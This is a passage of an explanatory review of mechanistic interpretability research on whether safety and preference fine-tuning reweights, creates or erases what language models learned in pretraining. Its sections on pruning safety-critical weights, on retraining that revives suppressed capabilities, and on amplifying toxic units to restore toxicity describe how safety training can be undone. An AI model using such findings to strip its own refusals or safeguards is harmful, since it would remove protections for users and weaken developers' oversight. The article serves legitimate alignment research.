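# Does safety and preference fine-tuning reweight what a language model learned in pretraining? The mechanistic evidence

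## What do pretraining and fine-tuning do, and how can their effects be told apart?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests, refuses harmful ones and avoids abusive language.

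Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, yet it greatly changes a model's behavior. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, offers ways to find out how. Post-training might build new mechanisms. It might reweight existing ones, leaving them in place and changing only how strongly, or when, each affects the answer. Or it might destroy some of what pretraining built. Knowing which of these is right would help explain the origin of a model's moral dispositions, which are its stable tendencies to respond in particular ways to morally relevant features of a situation.

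### One request, from tokens to answer

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant, "How do I pick a lock?" Software first wraps the request in a chat template, marker tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and splits the result into tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 medium, a small, old model often studied in this research, uses 1,024 numbers per token.

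That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector of activations at each position in the text. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice, first from its attention heads and then from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

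leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. Because layers only ever add, the final vector equals the starting vector plus every layer's contribution, and researchers can take that sum apart.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, then adds in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. Because information never moves backwards, Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that information about a text can reach the answer only through the positions that come after the text. In the lock example, those are mostly template tokens. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched such positions for the direction that controls refusal.

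The MLP works on each position separately. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write its output as a sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ is a key vector, $v_i$ is the value vector paired with it, and $f$ is a function that, in its most common textbook form, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points the same way as the key. With this $f$, the layer adds twice the value vector to the stream when the product is 2 and nothing when it is −1. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such pairs in each of its 24 layers.

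Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined what the keys match. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, retrieved the 25 text fragments that best matched each key, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key in layer 13 matched fragments ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. Lower layers mostly matched surface features such as a shared last word. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, the token a value vector ranked highest was the actual next token in its key's best-matching fragment only up to 3.5% of the time, though this is far above chance (0.0004%). A layer's prediction also usually didn't come from one pair. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least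 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value vector.

The value vector is the same for every input, while its coefficient depends on the input. If a value vector makes insults more likely, fine-tuning can rewrite the vector, or leave it alone and shift $x$ so that the key no longer matches. Both changes improve the model's output, but only the first removes what the vector stored. Newer models such as Llama 3 compute the coefficient with an extra multiplication, but the layer's output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

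After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

### Three kinds of training

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with example dialogues in which an assistant answers well, so the model learns to imitate them.

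In preference tuning, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the older recipe, in which developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. They subtract from the reward a penalty, scaled by a number $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model after SFT. Without the penalty, the language model can start producing text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

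Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without the reward model or the reinforcement learning. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer with probability $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model gives it with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. The loss depends only on the difference,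 so it can fall even while both answers become less likely.

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Suppose training then makes the preferred answer four times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected answer a quarter as likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the expression in the brackets is $0.5 \times (\ln 4 - \ln \tfrac14) \approx 1.39$, and $\sigma(1.39) = 0.8$. In Rafailov and colleagues' gradient formula, the weight on each pair is one minus this value, so it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. The same shift would have cut the weight to 0.06 with $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.43 with $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference model before the weight becomes small.

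The loss contains no separate penalty for drift; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it, the constraint is implicit in the use of the reference model. It comes from the solution of the original objective,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward. The ideal tuned model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. An answer that the reference model could never produce stays at zero.

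That formula reweights answers, but it doesn't show that preference tuning reweights the model's internals. It constrains the output probabilities, not the network's weights. A network could in principle reach the same probabilities through many different internal mechanisms, so finding out which one it uses requires examining the network itself.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning creates new capabilities or modulates existing ones. They listed several ways an unwanted capability could seem to disappear: fine-tuning could add a small transformation on top of it, delete it, or make the model rely more on a competing capability. The first and third are forms of reweighting, or close to it. Fine-tuning could therefore reweight existing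 capabilities, delete them, or create new mechanisms, and these three hypotheses lead to different predictions.

| Fine-tuning... | Weights | Activations | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| installs new mechanisms | Substantial changes, including in parts the base model made little use of | Features in the fine-tuned model with no counterpart in the base model | The base model needs a lot of data to acquire the new conduct |
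| reweights existing ones | Small changes, perhaps low-rank, meaning along only a few directions of a weight matrix | The same directions in both models, active at different strengths or on different inputs | A few examples bring the old conduct back |
| erases old ones | Changes to the weights that carried the old capability | No usable trace of the old representation | Recovering the old conduct costs about as much as learning it did originally |

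Jain and colleagues tested the retraining prediction in settings where they knew the right answer in advance. In one task, they compiled a small transformer that counts how often one letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning strings, the second letter outnumbered the first by a fixed amount, so the model could get these right by running its old counter and adding a constant. They call this kind of addition a wrapper. Across their experiments, fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capability, and pruning a few weights or neurons or training for a few steps on the old task could bring it back. These were toy models, with some supporting tests on a model trained on simple children's stories, so the experiments show that wrappers can occur but not how often they occur in a large assistant.

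No column of the table is decisive alone. Many tiny weight changes can add up to different behaviour, as Lee and colleagues found when they trained GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic text. Quick recovery of a capability is strong evidence that it wasn't completely erased, but a model may also relearn something quickly because it kept related skills, so the fair comparison is with a similar model that never had the capability. The boundary between the first two hypotheses is also unclear, because a wrapper is a small new mechanism.

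### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the reweighting view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It proposes that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which "subdistribution of formats", among those it has already learned, to use in conversation with a user. To test this, *LIMA* fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 selected prompts and answers. Human raters judged its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malevolent, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent.

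That early experiment gave only indirect evidence, reasoning that if a little data is enough, the model must already have had the capability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that performance in mathematics, coding and other skills kept rising with more fine-tuning examples, and that suitably trained models could take in new knowledge. It called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Safety may be an exception, though. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of alignment that amounts to a shallow change in how the model selects tokens. Adding this part to a base model was enough for safety and for removing toxicity, but left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness.

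The disagreement was partly about words, since "knowledge" and "format" had no exact meaning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that pretrained models make this program short for many hard tasks. On some of their tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Pretrained checkpoints could reach strong scores, but reaching their best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut the required length by orders of magnitude.

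This is clearer, but it measures how much information an adaptation adds, not what it does inside the network. A few kilobytes could amplify an existing feature or specify a small new circuit. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, which are fairly different from refusal or moral judgement.

### The research tools

A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about some property, such as whether a request is harmful. Most of the tools assume that a property varies along a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, subtract the average activations over harmless instructions from the average over harmful ones.

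Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and activations averaged (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. If a new request produces $x = (2, 1)$, its projection onto this direction is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. The harmful average projects to 6.4 and the harmless average to 1.4, so the new request looks harmless along this direction. But if the harmful prompts also happened to be longer, $r$ would partly track length.

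A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property. **A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.** *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that, in controlled tests, probes recovered properties with high accuracy even when the model's task did not require them. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could decode three variables from models that process nested brackets: the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets and the bracket currently waiting to be closed. Removing the first two from the activations had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the waiting bracket severely impaired it.

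The gap also appears in a chat model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features most aligned with a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the features to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, while removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's direction as a whole did affect behaviour, but a probe's weights are a poor guide to which of its features matter.

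A complicated probe may also compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the model, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes. Barez and colleagues advise checking for this by running the same probe on random labels. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form too complex for the probe.

Steering adds a direction to the activations as the model runs, to test whether it affects behaviour. In the example, $x + r = (5, 5)$, and the projection rises from 2 to 7. If the model now refuses a harmless request, the direction can cause refusals. But it may not be the only representation of refusal, and the model may not rely on it in normal use. The new projection of 7 is also above the harmful average, and adding a large vector can produce activations that no real prompt would.

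Ablation removes something and looks for what breaks. For a direction, the rule is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r,$$

which here gives $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The new projection is 0, and whatever lay at right angles to the direction is untouched. If refusals stop, they depended on the direction. If nothing happens, the model may have a backup route, so a null result is weak evidence that it ignored the information. Removal can also be incomplete, or take other properties with it.

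Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, and it is especially well suited to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. A researcher can run the fine-tuned model on the lock request but substitute the base model's activations at one layer and position. If the model then answers instead of refusing, the two models' activations at that spot differ in a way that matters for refusing. The result depends on which layers and positions the researcher tries, and locating an effect doesn't show how the network computes it.

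Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features they didn't think to probe for, because they don't have to choose a property in advance. They train it to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one input. But Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that the MLP's own key-value pairs are nearly as easy to interpret as SAE features.

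Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and according to Barez and colleagues, current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. This makes it harder to tell new mechanisms from reweighted ones. When a feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model, researchers still have to test whether it does by intervening in both models.

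## How much of the network does fine-tuning change?

If fine-tuning only reweights what a model already has, the weights shouldn't need to move far. Anyone can check this for an open model by subtracting the old weight matrices from the new ones. A change can be small because it alters few entries, acts along few directions, or moves each entry only slightly, and it can be small in one of these ways but large in another.

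### Low-rank and sparse changes

Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the size of the attention matrices in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. It has 16.8 million entries. The simplest change to it, called a rank-one change, is the product of two vectors:

$$\Delta W = b\,a^\top, \qquad \Delta W x = (a \cdot x)\, b.$$

A rank-one change to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix adds the product $ba^\top$ of two vectors. For an input $x$, this adds $b$ to the layer's output, scaled by the dot product of $a$ and $x$. The two vectors contain 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the matrix. A rank-eight change is a sum of eight such products and needs 65,536 numbers, or 0.4%. An unrestricted change can have any rank up to 4,096.

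A change to a matrix is called sparse if it leaves most entries the same, and this is independent of whether the change is low-rank. A rank-one change can alter every entry, because each entry of $\Delta W$ is a number from $b$ times a number from $a$. If training altered only the 4,096 entries on the diagonal, the change would have full rank but leave 99.98% of the matrix the same.

The idea that fine-tuning needs few directions goes back to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020). The intrinsic dimension of a task is, roughly, the smallest number of adjustable parameters with which training can still find a good solution. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) used a related idea to develop a practical method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix and trains only the thin matrices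 whose product is $\Delta W$. When LoRA works, we learn that a low-rank change is enough for the task, but not what change unrestricted training would make.

### What reinforcement learning leaves alone

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training that could change any weight. Reinforcement learning, which the paper defines to include DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model kept 81.4% of its weights through DPO, and the 70-billion-parameter version kept 95.2%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% through more than 8,000 steps of reasoning training that started directly from a base model. SFT left only 6 to 15% of weights unchanged.

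The changes were spread over nearly all layers and matrices. In the four models Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the updates had an average rank over 99% of the maximum, so they were sparse but not low-rank. The researchers then repeated the DPO training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. In the new model, 94% of the weights had the same values as in the first, and its average score was slightly higher (41.9 against 40.3).

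One might expect the penalty for drifting from the reference model to explain the sparsity, but removing it barely mattered (68.8% of weights unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). What mattered was how close the training text was to text the model already produced. Crossing the training method with the kind of text gives these shares of unchanged weights:

| Training text | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
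| Unlike the model's own output | 6.8% | under 8% |
| Close to the model's own output | 69.4% and 91.2% | 81.4% |

The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models, but they vary far more between rows than between columns. When a model already gives the training answers a high probability, there is little for training to correct.

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is rounded away. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement-learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights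 received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same after rounding. Training software often also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which almost every weight changes. In one run described in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of the weights in that copy stayed the same after an update.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the unchanged weights again in *The Path Not Taken*, using a test designed for bfloat16. They found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. The gap between the two is therefore real, even if the earlier figures were somewhat high. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

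Rounding can't explain where the visible changes land, however. Zhu and colleagues examined five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, an average pair of runs shared 55 to 60% of the weights that either had changed, against 37 to 47% expected by chance. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, trace such patterns to the model's sensitivity to each weight $\theta_i$ before training begins:

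$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

The average runs over prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. If changing a weight slightly hardly affects the probabilities of those answers, $F_i$ is close to zero. They prove that the expected gradient on a weight is at most $\sqrt{F_i}$ times a factor that depends on the training signal. They then trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, updating only the 0.1% of weights with the highest $F_i$, and got 85% of the improvement from training all the weights. With 5% of the weights they got 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse. Since $F_i$ is computed without a reward, the pretrained model seems to determine much of where training can have an effect, whatever the training is for.

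Two training runs can change the same weights in different ways, though. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the weight updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning were nearly at right angles in every layer.

Papers also disagree about the rank of these updates. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as low-rank yet effective, and Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank-one LoRA can match unrestricted training in reinforcement learning. I expect both sides are right about what they measured, because rank counts every direction of change, however slight.

 

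Suppose $\Delta W$ stretches inputs by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along each of the other 4,095. Its rank is 4,096, but the first direction accounts for 99.6% of the change, measured by the sum of the squared stretch factors. Rounding each entry can also turn a low-rank change into a full-rank one.

Nearly all these reinforcement-learning runs trained models on mathematics or code. The DPO experiments most closely resemble the training that makes an assistant polite or cautious.

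### Wrappers and revived capabilities

Jain and colleagues used toy experiments to investigate what the changed weights do, which counting them doesn't reveal. Besides the compiled letter-counter, they studied small transformers that learned to count from examples, which is closer to how a language model acquires an ability. In pretraining, the models learned to count particular letters in strings from an artificial grammar. Counting b made up 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples, and most of the rest involved counting a. In fine-tuning, the models had to count b. In some fine-tuning runs, every string had exactly one more b than a, which again allowed the shortcut of counting a and adding a constant.

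Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining took the shortcut, and did well on new strings only if those strings also had the extra b. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged the new skill, as one would expect if those neurons did the adding. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the activations. Both results are evidence that fine-tuning had added a wrapper and left the old capability intact.

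Fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper, a small change on top of what the model learned in pretraining. When the learning rate was ten times higher, probes recovered the count learned in pretraining less well in the models that had rarely counted b before fine-tuning. In the compiled model, the attention pattern itself changed when the learning rate was high and the data offered no shortcut. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate on data where a shortcut works favours wrappers, but other fine-tuning may not.

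Jain and colleagues also trained the models to count a again. Their abstract describes revival "after only a few gradient steps", but the experiments took more. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had often counted b in pretraining needed 100 to 1,000 steps to recover, and models that had rarely counted b needed about 3,000. A control model that had first learned to count b took 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Having the old capability therefore saved about a third of the steps for the models that had rarely counted b, which had the clearest wrappers.

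The test on children's stories gave a similar result. Models first learned to write stories with plot twists, and fine-tuning then discouraged the twists. Under one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, against 31% in the control. After 300 steps it was 69% or 81%, against 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Some of what the models had learned about writing twists had clearly survived the fine-tuning, though the control also learned quickly.

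### An existing mechanism, strengthened

Jain and colleagues chose tasks in which a wrapper could work. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) instead examines a skill that Llama-7B's fine-tuning hadn't targeted. The model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q, and so on for seven boxes, and must then complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gets this right 66% of the time, and 82% after fine-tuning on arithmetic.

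To find the mechanism, they replaced activations along individual paths between attention heads with activations from a scrambled version of the task, and kept the heads where this hurt performance most. The resulting circuit has 72 heads in four groups. The first group appears to gather information about each statement. The second uses it to work out the position of the right object in the text, and the third carries that position to the end of the prompt. Only the fourth group looks up the word at that position, "apple", and copies it into the answer.

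They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of all other heads with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

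In the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the original model's circuit alone outperformed the whole original model. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the object-fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to match the fine-tuned model's. Copying would probably fail if the two models encoded the information in unrelated ways, so this result is good evidence that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism.

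Fine-tuning also enlarged the circuit. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all the original ones. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original heads but were not part of the base model's circuit. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened the circuit, but it did more than amplify the original heads. Restricting fine-tuning to low-rank changes made little difference, as Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had similar accuracy and mechanisms. The study covers a single skill, and Vicuna-7B, the version most like a chat assistant, hardly improved at it.

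### Does safety occupy its own part of the network?

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama2-chat that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. These made up about 3% of the weights or, in a separate analysis of directions in the weight matrices, about 2.5% of the ranks. With them removed, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse over 90% of harmful requests in some tests, up from zero. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. The 13-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

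The share is small only when it excludes everything that safety and general ability have in common. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for safety without this exclusion, general accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing only the most important of the 4,096 directions in each matrix lowered it to 38%. A model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, so most of what refusal depends on also serves other purposes. Freezing the safety-critical weights did not reliably preserve refusals through further fine-tuning, which suggests that training can undo refusals by changing other weights.

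These experiments used only finished chat models. They show which weights refusal depends on, but safety training may have left some of those weights at their pretrained values.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's for five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then ranked the directions of the difference by how much of the change each accounted for. Some proposed defences assume that the leading directions encode safety. If so, a harmful update should interact with them differently from a useful one.

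To test this, they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update along the leading alignment directions. About the same share of the update survived in both cases. Per unit of change, updates along these directions were generally more effective than updates along random ones, but they made the mathematics model better at mathematics and the harmful model more harmful. The advantage was often modest. In Llama 3.2 1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, the harmfulness score was 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls.

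Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematical performance. The leading directions of the useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with those of the alignment update. They got the same general results with models whose safety training consisted only of DPO.

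Wei and colleagues' small region and Ponkshe and colleagues' null result conflict less than they appear to. Both groups found that the parts with the greatest effect on safety also greatly affect everything else. Wei and colleagues subtracted these shared parts and isolated a small remainder, which Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test. Ponkshe and colleagues' result is strong evidence against treating the main directions of an alignment update as a safety module.

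They also compared activations, and found that harmful prompts didn't consistently share more main directions with other harmful prompts than with mathematics problems. This doesn't rule out a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. Two sets of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different means along one of them, and a difference-in-means direction would capture that difference.

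### From few weights changed to little learned

Preference tuning leaves most weights unchanged, but this doesn't mean it teaches the model little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve hard reasoning problems while 86% of its weights stayed the same. If the share of changed weights measured learning, SFT, which changes nearly every weight, would teach far more than reinforcement learning does. Sparse changes are common in ordinary task training, so finding them after safety training is not evidence that safety is especially shallow.

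Small changes can also have large effects, because a layer adds up thousands of them. Let $a$ and $b$ be vectors of length 1 whose 4,096 entries are all 1/64. Adding the rank-one matrix $b\,a^\top$ to a layer's weight matrix changes each entry by only 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. But an input with a projection of 5 onto $a$ now produces an output 5 units further along $b$. Inputs at right angles to $a$ produce the same output as before. A change like this could be nearly invisible in a comparison of weights and in most conversations, but decisive in the few where inputs have a large projection onto $a$. Lee and colleagues' detoxified GPT-2 medium is a real example of small changes adding up.

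A more informative measure is how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, found that how much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on how far its output probabilities on the new task diverge from the old ones. Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions that keep this divergence small, while SFT can arrive at solutions arbitrarily far from the original model. An average divergence can still hide a few important differences. *Sparse but Critical* reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems shifts only a small fraction of a model's next-token distributions.

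Small updates support the narrower conclusion that pretraining supplied most of what the new behaviour requires. Adding a few thousand numbers to an untrained network wouldn't produce an assistant that can tell a burglar's question from a locksmith's. But the size of an update doesn't show whether it strengthened an existing connection or created a new one. Suppose that in a rank-one update $b\,a^\top$, $a$ is a direction that was already active on harmful requests and $b$ is one that already made apologies more likely. Both directions come from pretraining, but the update strengthens a connection if the base model already linked them weakly and creates one if it didn't. The update could have the same size, rank and sparsity in either case, so telling the two cases apart requires comparing what the base and fine-tuned models compute.

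## What happens to toxic features when a model is trained not to use them?

Toxic language (insults, slurs and other abuse) is convenient for comparing what base and fine-tuned models compute, because base models produce plenty of it and software can score it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the source of the test prompts in much of this research, examined whether further training could make a model "forget" the toxic text in its pretraining data. More pretraining on selected text made unprompted toxicity rarer, but the models could still produce toxic text when prompted.

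A model that stops producing insults may have lost the features behind them (removal), or it may have kept the features and stopped using them (bypassing). The two can look the same on a toxicity test, but bypassing may be much easier to undo.

### Units that promote toxic words

Lee and colleagues began with GPT-2 medium, before any fine-tuning. They trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, using the last layer's residual stream averaged over each comment. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the MLPs' value vectors, so they ranked all 98,304 value vectors by how closely their directions match the probe's and kept the top 128.

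Multiplying a value vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives each token a score. The vector makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely. One vector in layer 19 promotes obscenities, along with "garbage" and "trash". Another in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". A value vector and its key together form a unit, or neuron, and different toxic units seem to promote different kinds of abusive language.

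They then had the model continue 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit extreme toxicity, and subtracted one vector at a time from the last layer's residual stream. An automated classifier rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. The average was 0.453 with no intervention, 0.305 after subtracting the layer-19 vector and 0.245 after subtracting the probe. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to about 23.5, so the model still wrote fairly normally. These directions affect the output. But subtracting a vector at the last layer lowers the model's scores for toxic words almost directly, so we learn little from this test about how the model arrives at those words.

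### The learned offset

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for the fine-tuning. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's most likely text. GPT-2 also generated the rejected one, but with a separate technique that used the probe to push the text towards toxicity. They trained GPT-2 on these pairs with DPO and stopped after about 6,000, when the model was no longer improving. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and perplexity was 23.3.

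Training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter, including the keys and values of the toxic units, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This is unsurprising because the preferred text was what the model would have written anyway, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that training on such text leaves most weights unchanged.

The activations of the toxic units did change: they fell. On the test prompts, the residual stream reaching layer 19 had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the region where it matched the toxic keys. Lee and colleagues call this shift a learned offset:

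$$\delta = x_{\mathrm{DPO}} - x_{\mathrm{GPT2}}.$$

For example, a unit might have key $k = (1, 0)$ and use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If the residual stream is $x = (0.5, 1)$, then $k \cdot x = 0.5$, so the unit fires and adds half its value vector to the stream. If fine-tuning makes earlier layers add an offset of $(-0.7, 0)$, the stream becomes $(-0.2, 1)$ and the product becomes $-0.2$, so the unit no longer fires, even though its key and value haven't changed.

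GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that turns $-0.2$ into about $-0.08$ instead of zero, which helps explain where the offset comes from. On any one prompt, most units have slightly negative activations. In the layers leading up to layer 19, most value vectors had shifted in the direction opposite to the offset, and multiplying by a negative activation reverses that shift, so it adds to the offset. With an activation of $-0.1$, a change of $-0.001$ along some direction adds $0.0001$ to the stream. Five thousand such units add 0.5, although no single value vector has changed noticeably.

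Multiplying the keys of seven toxic units by ten brought toxicity back to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. This is strong evidence that DPO did not remove the units, but much weaker evidence that it worked by silencing them, because amplifying them tenfold could make a model abusive however it had been fine-tuned.

### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic units

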